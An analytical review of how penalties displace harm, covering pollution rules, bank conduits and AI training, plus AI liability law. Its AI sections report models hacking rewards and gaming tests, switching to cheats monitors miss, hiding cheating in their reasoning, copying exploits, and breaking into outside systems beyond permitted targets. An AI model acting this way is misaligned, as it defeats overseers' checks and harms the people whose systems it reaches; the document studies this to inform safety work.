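All the factories that paid the carbon price were in California, so some other change affecting large factories there after 2013 could produce a similar pattern. Lee and Kaul partly address this by showing that releases rose more in industries that received fewer free allowances. Even so, the true uncertainty is probably wider than their interval.

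### How banks kept the risk and avoided the charge

Banks pay for risk through capital requirements. For every $100 of ordinary loans, a bank had to raise about $8 from its shareholders, who take the first losses. Shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do, so the rule made risky assets more expensive to hold. The rule follows Pigou's reasoning, since a failing bank also hurts other banks and businesses.

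*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) describes how banks avoided this charge before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. A bank would set up a separate company, called a conduit, to buy assets such as mortgages that took three to five years to pay off. The conduit paid for them by selling short-term debt, mostly to money market funds. This debt usually came due within 30 days, and the conduit repaid it by selling more. By July 2007, conduits owed $1.3 trillion in such debt.

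The funds were willing to buy it because the bank guaranteed repayment. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to repay no matter what happened to the assets, and regulators required as much capital as if the bank owned them. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to repay only if the assets weren't in default. Regulators took this to mean that investors bore the risk of bad loans, and in the United States they required no capital at first and, from 2004, a tenth of the normal amount.

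But the banks defined default so that the debt would almost always come due before the assets counted as in default. Investors who saw trouble coming could take their money back at the next repayment date, and the bank then had to cover the shortfall, just as it would have under a credit guarantee. On $1 billion of mortgages, a bank needed about $80 million of capital with a credit guarantee and $8 million with the wording it chose.

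Acharya and colleagues estimate that the full capital charge would have cost about 0.4% of a conduit's assets a year, while the few banks that published figures earned about 0.1%. With the full charge, a bank would have lost $3 million a year on $1 billion of assets, so few banks would have set up conduits. With a tenth of the charge, a bank made about $600,000 a year on the same assets.

Other evidence also suggests that avoiding the charge was an important motive:

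- Conduits stopped growing in 2001, when the collapse of the energy company Enron led accounting authorities to review such arrangements. After US regulators confirmed the low charge in 2004, commercial banks' conduits with liquidity guarantees grew from $500 billion to $900 billion in under three years.
- Among 126 large banks, those with less shareholders' money relative to their assets made more use of liquidity guarantees. Acharya and colleagues found no such link for credit guarantees, which offered similar protection but no saving.
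- Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on a bank's own books, and banks there sponsored no conduits.

Banks' official capital ratios hardly reflected their use of conduits. The ratios compared capital with assets weighted by their supposed risk, and conduit assets counted for little or nothing. A bank's ratio was only weakly related to its use of conduits, because banks used conduits to keep the ratio healthy.

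In August 2007, worried investors stopped renewing the debt, and by December the total had fallen to $833 billion. Conduits that owed 97.5% of the debt had repaid their investors by the end of 2008 or were still repaying them, and no investor with a liquidity guarantee lost money. Acharya and colleagues estimated the losses at $68 billion if the assets lost 5% of their value and $204 billion if they lost 15%, with nearly all of it falling on the banks. Citigroup had sponsored $93 billion of conduit debt, slightly more than its regulatory capital.

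The charge applied to one type of contract, so the banks switched to another with almost the same risk. The displacement ratio was therefore close to one, as when Yudkowsky's imagined system switches from heroin to cocaine. The conduits may have made matters worse, because many banks now depended on investors who could all withdraw in the same week.

But conduits are a poor example of an unforeseen harm. US accounting authorities tried in 2003 to put them back on the banks' books, but in 2004 the bank regulators told banks to ignore that change when calculating their capital. Spain and Portugal had closed the gap with an ordinary rule. Tax authorities often have anti-avoidance rules for arrangements whose legal form hides their substance, and a similar rule might have caught the conduits.

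### Why the sulphur market went better

The US market for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, is the best-known success among pollution prices. A 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act capped power plants' total emissions and let them trade allowances, and sulphur emissions fell steeply. *Looking Back at Fifty Years of the Clean Air Act* (Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on the whole act and describes a significant fall in air pollution since 1970.

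The sulphur market left less room for the kinds of avoidance that Gibson, and Acharya and colleagues, found. Once it covered large power plants nationwide, a company gained nothing by moving production between states, because every ton these plants emitted needed an allowance. Using simulations, Fowlie (2009), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, finds that if California capped greenhouse gases from its own power stations but exempted electricity from other states, it would get about a third of the reductions that full coverage would bring, at more than twice the cost per ton. Fowlie also shows that partial coverage can be better than full coverage, depending on which firms are dirtier.

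Measurement was also better. Monitors in the smokestacks recorded what came out, so a plant couldn't lower its bill by renaming the activity, as banks did with their guarantees. A company could still have tried to tamper with the monitors, but that would have been fraud, which is riskier than using a loophole.

The way plants cut their emissions probably helped as well. Many switched to coal with less sulphur, so less sulphur entered their boilers and less could end up in rivers. According to Legal Planet's *Taking A Data-Driven Tour of Air Pollution Law* (2022), only two railroads carried most of this coal, and they raised their prices for the plants that needed it most, which used up some of the savings. The higher prices moved money from power companies to railroads without adding to the pollution.

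Plants that installed scrubbers to wash their smoke created a new waste stream. Gibson mentions a power plant that installed scrubbers in response to lawsuits over its smoke, then discharged the waste into a river. The EPA did not issue a rule on such discharges until 2015. None of these studies measured how much pollution the sulphur market moved into water, so the view that it moved little rests on the market's design and on the switch to cleaner coal.

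### How much harm moved

The estimates use different units, so they don't combine into a single displacement ratio.

| Rule or price | Where the harm could go | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on airborne particles (Gibson) | Water, at the same factory | Up 105%, or very roughly half a pound per pound removed from the air |
| US limits on airborne particles (Gibson) | Air, at the company's other factories | Up 11%, cancelling perhaps half the cut |
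| US air rules, iron and steel (Greenstone) | Water and land | No evidence of a shift |
| US ozone rules (Samy Soliman) | Air, at the company's other factories | Cancelled the whole cut |
| California's carbon price (Lee and Kaul) | Toxic releases | Up 34% |
| Carbon cap on California's own power stations, simulated (Fowlie) | Power stations in other states | About two-thirds of the possible reduction lost |
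| Bank capital requirements (Acharya and colleagues) | Conduits with liquidity guarantees | Nearly all the risk stayed with the banks |

These cases make displacement look more common than it is, because they aren't a fair sample of all priced harms. Economists tend to look for displacement where they already suspect it, and conduits drew attention because they collapsed. Researchers have little reason to write about loopholes when firms simply paid a charge or responded to it by doing less harm.

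Gaps in the data, on the other hand, can hide shifts from one harm to another. Gibson, Samy Soliman, and Lee and Kaul all relied on the Toxic Release Inventory, which covers only large factories and the chemicals on the EPA's list. A factory that replaced a listed chemical with an unlisted one would appear cleaner, however poisonous the replacement was. Researchers can measure shifts only to harms that someone has already thought to record, so the least expected shifts are the most likely to be missing from the data.

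The statistics are also poor at revealing rare disasters. The three pollution studies measured emissions on a logarithmic scale, which works for studying typical factories but shrinks extreme values. Samy Soliman also trimmed the highest and lowest figures in each year. Suppose a thousand factories each release the same amount, and a new charge leads one to switch to a method that releases a thousand times as much. Total pollution doubles, but the average on a logarithmic scale rises by about 0.7%, which none of these studies could have distinguished from chance.

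## What AI systems do when known misbehaviour is penalised

A language model's developer stops penalising it when training ends, and what remains are the tendencies it learned. The model therefore usually has no penalty to look up before it acts, unlike a factory manager, who can check the carbon price before deciding what to do with the waste.

Unlisted harms raise a different worry for AI training than for firms. A firm can work out a new method on paper, but training directly affects only the actions that come up during training. The dispositions a model learns can still spread to behaviour that nobody scored. A model that learns not to fake one kind of test result might become more honest in general, or it might fake a different kind. We can't predict which from the penalties alone.

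Like firms, AI systems can also face penalties when they act. An agent might read in its instructions that breaking a rule loses points, or see another agent penalised for breaking one. There is less evidence about this kind of penalty.

### Penalising one cheat out of several

Most of the relevant experiments concern reward hacking, which means scoring well on an objective in a way its designer didn't want. Few measure what happens to hacks that aren't penalised. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained a small open language model, Qwen3-8B, to combine a few integers into a target number, using each integer once. The model submits its answer along with the program that checks it, and earns full reward if the answer passes. It can therefore cheat by submitting a fake checker that passes everything,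 deleting the rule about using each integer once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. An automatic monitor caught every fake checker but none of the other cheats.

Before this training, the model cheated on 4.7% of its attempts. After training without a penalty, it handed in a fake checker on more than half of its attempts. After training with a penalty, it handed in no fake checkers but deleted the rule on about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6% before training. The size of the penalty made little difference, just as a higher charge on method A does nothing to discourage method B.

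With the penalty, the total cheating rate was about 28%. The penalty removed more than 50 percentage points of listed cheating and added at most 28 points of unlisted cheating, a displacement ratio of no more than about 0.56. All the cheats are about equally bad because they leave the original puzzle unsolved, so the penalty did more good than harm. But a developer who relied on the monitor would see no cheating in a model that cheated six times as often as before training.

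Ward and colleagues found the same pattern in six simpler tasks with a much smaller model. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and received slightly more reward for padding its answer with "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor detected every word except "indeed", and the penalised model learned to use "indeed" consistently.

These results show that displacement can happen, but not how often it does, because Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which penalties fail. The unlisted cheats were also easy to find. In the number game, the model was already occasionally deleting the rule when training began.

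Ward and colleagues then gave the models trained on the number game a set of ordinary programming problems. Here the models could cheat in a way the game didn't allow, by writing the expected answers into the program instead of computing them.

| Cheat on the programming problems | Before training on the game | After training, no penalty | After training, fake checkers penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
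| Writing in the expected answers | 8.8% | 31.2% | 28.8% |
| Fake checker | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.4% |
| Other changes to the tests | 2.7% | 12.5% | 10.1% |
| Total | 11.5% | 62.9% | 39.3% |

The penalty's effect on fake checkers carried over to the new problems, but the penalty had little effect on the other cheats. These were much more common than before training but no more common than without the penalty, so the penalty did not shift cheating from fake checkers to other methods. The figures are averages over three training runs, and the 28.8% could easily be off by ten percentage points.

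### When the penalty covers every cheat

*Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the number game, reports a more encouraging result. Its penalty applied to every cheat, because every cheat involves changing something in the files that the model is supposed to leave alone, and a simple comparison of the files reveals any change. Qwen2.5-7B cheated on up to 96% of attempts without the penalty and on fewer than 20% with it.

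Penalising tampering in the number game also reduced a kind of cheating that nobody had penalised. On two sets of programming problems, some solutions passed the visible tests by cheating, typically by writing in the expected answers. The penalty cut the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on the other. The 15% was still well above the 3% that the model started with.

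This may be partly because the penalty was fairly mild. Cheating still earned at least a quarter of the full reward, while an honest failure earned nothing. Even at the highest penalty, cheating had a higher expected reward whenever the model had less than a one-in-four chance of solving the puzzle honestly.

The two experiments used different models and measured cheating differently, so comparing them is only suggestive. One plausible explanation for the different results is that Ward and colleagues' version still gave full reward for cheating that took the right form, so training did not teach the model to avoid cheating in general. The other version penalised every form of cheating. If this explanation is right, penalising a broad category such as tampering will discourage unlisted harms more than penalising one named example.

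Gaps in a penalty also do less damage when they are random. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems whose tests it could tamper with. They compared realistic monitors, which tend to miss the same kinds of cheating each time, with artificial ones that made mistakes at random. Over ten training runs per condition, artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy. If every kind of cheating is equally likely to escape detection, the model gains nothing by switching from one kind to another.

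The same distinction applies to firms. A court can raise damages to make up for victims who never sue, but firms are never penalised for a pollutant missing from the list. Wong and colleagues also found that including easier problems in training reduced cheating. This resembles paying for method C in the three-method example, since both make the honest option more rewarding.

Some penalties have worked without any obvious displacement. An earlier workshop paper by the same three researchers, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, reported that its best methods produced no significant increase in reward hacking in two settings, one involving programming and one involving medical advice. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes a collection of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. The group had more trouble than expected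 getting models to cheat, and found that cheating spread from one problem to another much more readily in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. A penalty's effect on unlisted cheats may also vary between models.

### Updating the list

A developer who finds a new hack can add it to the list. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares two ways of doing this in creative writing and clinical counselling, where a scoring model trained on people's preferences judges the answers. Retraining the scoring model on known exploits didn't stop reward hacking. Discovering and penalising new exploits during training worked better. The answers kept improving for longer and sounded more natural.

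This supports the view that a list of penalties works better when someone keeps revising it. But the method can penalise a pattern only after it appears in the model's answers. That is enough for formulaic prose, which does little damage before anyone notices it, but not for an action that causes a catastrophe the first time the model takes it.

Under Ward and colleagues' remedy, the model gets the reward without penalty even when their monitor catches it cheating, but training stores most of what it learns from the cheat in a separate set of parameters, which the developers later delete. The model gains nothing by finding a cheat that the monitor would miss, because the cheats it catches bring the same reward. In the number game, this reduced cheating of all kinds to 1.6%. The remedy can still fail when the cheats that the monitor catches have too little in common with the others. In one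 of the simpler tasks, swapping which cheats the monitor could catch left the finished model cheating about 60% of the time.

### Penalties that a system can read

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, put a language model in a position closer to that of a regulated firm. They built 72 simulated rule systems, including 32 based on real regulations as they stood before certain loopholes were closed. The model read the rules and the scoring formula, including its penalties, and wrote plans for scoring well. A second model worked out what each plan would achieve. Training then rewarded the better plans, so the penalties shaped the model's dispositions, and the model could also read them as it planned.

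Without being told to look for loopholes, the model rediscovered 61% of the changes that had closed loopholes in the real regulations. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed its first success but barely reduced how many loopholes it found. This is what one would expect if the best plans did little that the formula penalised, because their total penalty would then stay small even after the increase.

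Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the simulation added a rule against it. In five simulations that ran ten times longer than usual, the highest scores came early, but the model kept finding loopholes. Many later plans used the same mechanism as before while complying with the wording of the new rule, much like the nearest unblocked strategies Yudkowsky described. Liu and colleagues think this happened because many new rules addressed the visible result of a loophole but not its cause.

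The set-up encouraged this search by giving a score of zero to any plan that broke one of the added rules and a bonus to any plan that beat the previous best. The loopholes in the real regulations weren't especially severe, with an AI judge rating them 1.9 on average on a scale from 1 to 4. But the simulation translated every plan into actions from a fixed list, so it couldn't have registered a catastrophe that its designers hadn't thought of.

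### Seeing someone else pay

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that could see how a system had treated other agents' cheating. Each agent was given a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and was told not to get around the test. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

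When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 96% copied it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated.

The notice about the penalised teammate is the closest these experiments come to showing an agent a price when it acts, and it prevented a good deal of cheating. But it isn't a clean test, because the agents weren't penalised themselves and also learned from the notice that the cheat had failed. Vaid suggests that even rejected cheats spread partly because they supplied a method. Every honest program failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat was the agents' only example of a program that passed. Publicising a penalty could also spread misbehaviour if it shows other agents how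 to do it.

Warnings from an honest teammate worked better in some cases. When the record didn't show whether the system had accepted a cheat, one warning cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 out of 84 to 18. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, training made more difference than any of these signals. The model never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Claude model, and notes that other researchers found that an earlier one copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

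Cheating can also spread too fast for anyone to penalise it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a simulation in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open mathematical problems. The agents had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the exploit had spread through the group, and the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

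### Do fixes reach failures that nobody measured?

A team at Anthropic tested whether AI agents could reduce misbehaviour in other models (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The agents worked on ten failures in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and reduced all ten. For each failure, their best method also worked on a test they had never seen and on a larger model. Improving a model's score on three to five tests carried over to other tests, but improving it on only one did not.

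The unseen tests measured only the failure the agents were trying to fix. They show that a remedy for deception reduced deception in new settings, but not how it affected the other nine failures. Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one failure can make another worse, so when they applied the approach to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they had an agent work on all ten together and rejected any method that made one significantly worse. A failure outside the ten could still have worsened, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot work on a failure that has no test.

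Most of the remedies did not penalise bad behaviour. To reduce agreement with mistaken beliefs, for example, the agents nearly always trained a model on better answers it had produced itself. The results are therefore better evidence about whether good behaviour generalises than about what penalising bad behaviour does.

Wong and colleagues mention an incident in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to a test. In response, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted targets when a task is very hard or impossible. With the usual safeguards off, its GPT-5.6 Sol model did so in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so in none.

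At the same time, Astra's written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than Sol's, according to OpenAI's safety overview as reported in eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. This would be a worrying kind of displacement if training had taught the model to hide misbehaviour instead of avoiding it. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalties had this effect. Training penalised agents whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in their reasoning, and under heavy optimisation the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

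But the comparison between Sol and Astra does not show that one change caused the other. Astra is also far more capable, which could by itself give it more control over what it writes. Testing whether it did would require two models that differ only in whether their training penalised going beyond permitted targets.

### A situation that nobody had tested

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic's pre-release testing hadn't revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe. It had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and couldn't be solved using only the permitted targets.

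Any list of harms would include breaking into other people's systems, but nobody had planned for the situation. A penalty in training may therefore fail to prevent even a listed harm if the circumstances differ from those in which the model learned to avoid it. A fine on a company doesn't have this weakness, because it applies wherever the company does the damage.

The incidents aren't evidence of displacement. The models were pursuing the tasks they had been given, and Anthropic found that they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It couldn't identify a single cause in their training, and this kind of reasoning hadn't become more common as training went on. A search that began with about 481 million records of model activity found no other incident as serious.

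Some evidence suggests that better training helps. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. More training aimed at good behaviour also reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training, which suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to the cases the models had practised.

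The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. If they would hold back in a real system, the test overstates the danger. But Mythos 5 had also said repeatedly, and wrongly, that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

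Awareness of being tested can also bias results in the other direction, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. More capable models may recognise tests more easily. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues tried to limit this bias by rejecting any method that made a model more likely to notice it was being tested. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, which also makes it harder to check whether a score of zero reflects good dispositions or recognition of the test.

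Mythos 5's behaviour also suggests a problem with prices that an agent weighs when it acts. An agent that can convince itself that the victims are simulated can presumably convince itself that the price is simulated too. Claude Opus 4.7 was easier to influence. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

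Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That precaution would have worked without anyone having to foresee what the models would do.

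## Why the largest harms are hard to charge for

Liability is the most promising way to price unlisted harms, because a court can make a company pay for a harm that nobody had thought of until it happened. But it works much less well for very large harms.

### What courts can charge for without a list

Most American lawsuits over accidents depend on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence would cover few AI harms. If someone driving a large SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk. As Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?*, the court doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Someone hurt by an AI system would have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, and a developer that had run all the usual tests would probably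 owe nothing. A negligence rule therefore needs a list of precautions rather than a list of harms, and nobody knows what that list should contain for AI.

Weil would use strict liability, under which those who cause harm pay for it however careful they were. American law already applies it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says that neither the government nor the leading companies know how to make an AI system safe, but the companies are better placed to find out. A company that expects to pay for whatever goes wrong has a reason to look for new precautions, or to wait six months for better tools.

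Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, also argues that liability suits AI better than a tax. A tax suits carbon emissions because officials can easily measure them but can hardly ever trace a particular climate harm to a particular emission. With AI, it is hard to measure in advance how much a company's choices add to the risk, but victims can often tell which system hurt them.

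Even strict liability has gaps. It covers foreseeable harms that come from whatever makes the activity dangerous, so a court that read "foreseeable" narrowly could decide that a company isn't liable for a new kind of harm. Lawsuits can't address some other harms at all. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of a company that publishes details of its model and so helps its rivals catch up. The leading companies may then hurry and take less care. If one of their systems injures someone, no court would make the company that published the details pay, even though it added to the risk.

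### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay what it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows how this makes liability a weaker deterrent. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm the same as one that does $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

The same is true of very large companies. A company worth $1 trillion that risks doing $20 trillion of harm can lose only $1 trillion, so it faces at most 5% of the expected cost. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, the expected harm is $20 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion. If the disaster leaves no working courts, the company pays nothing. The company also gains nothing by reducing the harm from $20 trillion to $2 trillion. That would save other people $18 billion on average, but the company would still expect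 to lose $1 billion.

Liability can therefore push a company towards the larger danger. Suppose the company can build an equally profitable product in two ways:

| Design | Chance of accident | Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Company's expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Second | 0.1% | $20 trillion | $20 billion | $1 billion |

Without liability, the company has no reason to prefer either design. Liability makes the second design $9 billion cheaper than the first, although it does twice as much harm on average. Courts would charge for both kinds of accident, so both harms are listed, but the company can't pay most of the charge for the larger one.

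Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a safety programme would halve the one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. Under strict liability, it cuts the company's expected bill from $1 billion to $500 million, so the company will spend up to $500 million on it. Under negligence, a company that runs the programme owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so it will spend up to $1 billion. This is a drawback of Weil's preference for strict liability. But negligence has this advantage only if the court knows that reasonable care includes the programme, and even $1 billion is far below the $10 billion of expected harm that the programme prevents.

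Individuals can often pay less in damages than companies can. A terrorist who uses an AI model to make a weapon may own almost nothing. One remedy Shavell lists is to extend liability to someone with more assets and some control over the injurer. A developer liable for its users' crimes could screen its customers or build in safeguards, and raise its prices to cover the cost. This would favour large developers, because small ones are more likely to be judgment-proof themselves.

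### What compulsory insurance can add

Insurance could cover harms that exceed a company's assets, but companies that need it for this have little reason to buy it. If a company with $30,000 in assets insures against $100,000 of liability, 70% of the premium covers losses it would never have had to pay. In Shavell's model, an injurer who can't cover the full harm and doesn't mind risk buys no insurance.

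Governments can make insurance compulsory. A company that had to insure fully against the one-in-1,000 disaster would pay a premium of about $20 billion, whatever its own assets, and would go ahead only if the product was worth that much. Weil proposes requiring AI companies to carry insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A company couldn't release a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead.

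The effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the company is. If it can, it will charge careful companies less. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and in Shavell's model a fully insured injurer takes no care at all. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy on its nuclear plant. The utility may skip extra inspections and staff training that wouldn't lower its premium, whereas without the policy it would have had its own $200 million at stake. An insurer can check fairly easily whether a plant has a safety device, but not how well the staff are trained. Careful testing of an AI model seems closer to staff training, and Weil accepts that insurers would need better methods of evaluating models.

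A government could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before taking part in a dangerous activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can exclude companies that ought to take part. For example, a chemical plant might have an expected accident cost of $100,000 but a worst case of several million. A requirement high enough to cover the worst case would exclude an owner who is willing to pay the $100,000 but doesn't have several million.

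Neither remedy is enough for a $20 trillion disaster. Weil told AXRP that, as he understood it, liability policies tended to cover at most about $10 billion. That is 0.05% of $20 trillion, and it would pay for about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that American regulators use. An insurer that owes at most $10 billion has no more reason than the company to care how far the damage exceeds that amount.

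### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil attributes most of the expected harm from AI to uninsurable risks, which are those that could lead to harm too large for any defendant or insurer to pay for. Since nobody could collect damages after such a disaster, he proposes collecting them earlier, from near misses, which are smaller harms that show a much larger one could have happened. The court would add punitive damages, beyond the victims' own losses, to cover the uninsurable risk that the company had taken.

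In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers for a risky drug. It deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. A court finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% risk of an uninsurable catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

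This award is large enough only if such a release almost always leads to a near miss. If just one release in five does, an award of $2 billion adds only $400 million to the expected cost of a release. The award then has to be $10 billion. Weil's general rule allows for this by spreading the expected cost of the catastrophe over the near misses that reach court. To charge the full amount, each award must equal the harm from the catastrophe divided by the number of near misses expected per catastrophe:

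| Near misses per catastrophe | Award for a $1 trillion catastrophe | Award for a $20 trillion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| 100 | $10 billion | $200 billion |
| 10 | $100 billion | $2 trillion |

A company worth $1 trillion couldn't pay the last of these, so the judgment-proof problem returns when near misses are rare. Weil makes the same point using the insurable maximum. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times that maximum, but ten would probably be too few to deter the most extreme risks.

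The jury must judge how large the risk of catastrophe should have looked when the company released the system, even though everyone knows by the time of the trial that the catastrophe didn't happen. Weil admits this is very difficult, but notes that a regulator deciding how strict to be must make a similar estimate, and before anything has gone wrong. He thinks juries can be quite inaccurate without weakening the incentive, provided they don't err consistently in one direction. The company responds to the damages it expects, so the scheme could work even if no one ever had to pay them.

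The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a stricter formula, in which damages grow with the number of items a case matches on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary, that it counts every item equally, and that many items don't have a yes-or-no answer. The formula also brings back a list, though this one affects how much victims are paid, not whether they are paid.

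### Removing the warning and leaving the danger

A company can avoid near-miss damages by preventing near misses, but whether this also makes a catastrophe less likely depends on how it prevents them. Suppose the company in the clinical trial has a 20% chance of a near miss and faces a $10 billion award, so its expected damages are $2 billion. It could spend $500 million retraining the system to be honest, which would make both the near miss and the catastrophe much less likely. Or it could spend $1 million to have a person phone each volunteer and check that they agreed freely. The calls would prevent the near miss and save the company the expected $2 billion, but leave the system as deceptive as before.

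Weil would therefore increase punitive damages the more that preventing the small harm would also prevent the large one. If phone calls are the cheapest way to protect the volunteers, punitive damages for this near miss should be small. The largest awards should go to cases where the cheapest remedy also makes the system safer in general. A system's failed attempt to take over the servers it runs on might be such a case, if no cheap precaution would have stopped it.

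The adjustment doesn't make the company buy the right remedy, although it avoids rewarding the wrong one. In this example, the company would pay for the phone calls even without punitive damages, because a 20% chance of owing $10 million in ordinary compensation has an expected cost of $2 million. The calls would prevent the near miss, leaving no opportunity to charge the company for the risk of catastrophe. The scheme needs a different near miss that would cost the company more to prevent.

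Weil told AXRP he worries that companies might fix the small cases without solving the large problem, though he writes in his 2024 article that he sees no strong reason to think this likely. The experiments on AI training give some reason for concern. When Ward and colleagues penalised a language model for one cheat, it switched to another that their monitor missed. But companies can plan further ahead than that model, and a company that understood the underlying fault might fix it to avoid many different lawsuits at once.

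Some catastrophes may give no warning. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, suggested that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some systems would try and fail, and others would reveal themselves early because they cared only about a narrow task. He added that even if one system had no near misses, a slightly different one might, and its developer would have to guard against that. He conceded that this might not hold for every kind of failure. If near misses are unlikely, liability gives companies too little reason to prevent the catastrophe. In that case, Weil would consider requiring approval before release, as regulators do for new drugs.

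### When developers and regulators disagree about risk

A company that could pay for any disaster might still not be careful enough, because it might not expect one. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose a product would earn $10 billion. The regulator sees a 1% chance that it does $2 trillion of harm, for an expected cost of $20 billion, but the developer puts the chance at 0.1% and expects to pay only $2 billion. Under liability, the developer would release the product, though the regulator would not. If they agreed about the risk and the developer could pay in full, they would make the same choice.

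An upfront tax of $20 billion would stop this release, whatever the developer believed. But Guerreiro and colleagues also consider testing, in which a developer first lets a limited number of people use the product. In their model, a test with *n* users has a chance of (*n*/*K*)^α of revealing how harmful the product is, where *K* is the number that makes this certain and α (alpha) is less than one. If immediate full release is too risky, the best number of test users is

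*n* = *K* × (α × *R* × *N*/*K*)^(1/(1 − α))

up to a maximum of *K*. *N* is the whole population. *R* compares the value of being able to release a product that passes the test with the cost of letting one more person use it during the test.

Suppose α is one half, *K* is one million and *N* is 100 million. If the regulator puts *R* at 0.01, the best test has 250,000 users. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well, so it values the test more. If it puts *R* at 0.02, it will want a million users, even if it pays a tax equal to the harm the regulator expects from the test.

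A higher tax could correct this if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was. But optimistic developers would then owe more, so every developer would claim to be pessimistic. A single rate leads some developers to test on too many people and others on too few.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the number of test users, then uses the results to approve the product or withdraw it. In the model, this achieves the best outcome without anyone needing to know what the developer believes. It also works when the developer can't pay more than it earns from sales, a condition under which liability fails even if the regulator and developer agree. A tax could do equally well if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that tested on the wrong number of people, but it would in effect be a limit on users.

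The policy is only as good as the regulator's beliefs, which the model treats as society's. The model also assumes that harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users, so a small test is nearly harmless. That assumption is reasonable for a product that spreads false information, but not for a system that could help its first malicious user make a biological weapon, or that could cause a catastrophe by itself during the test. If a release can't be reversed, the regulator can only allow or forbid it based on the evidence available beforehand.

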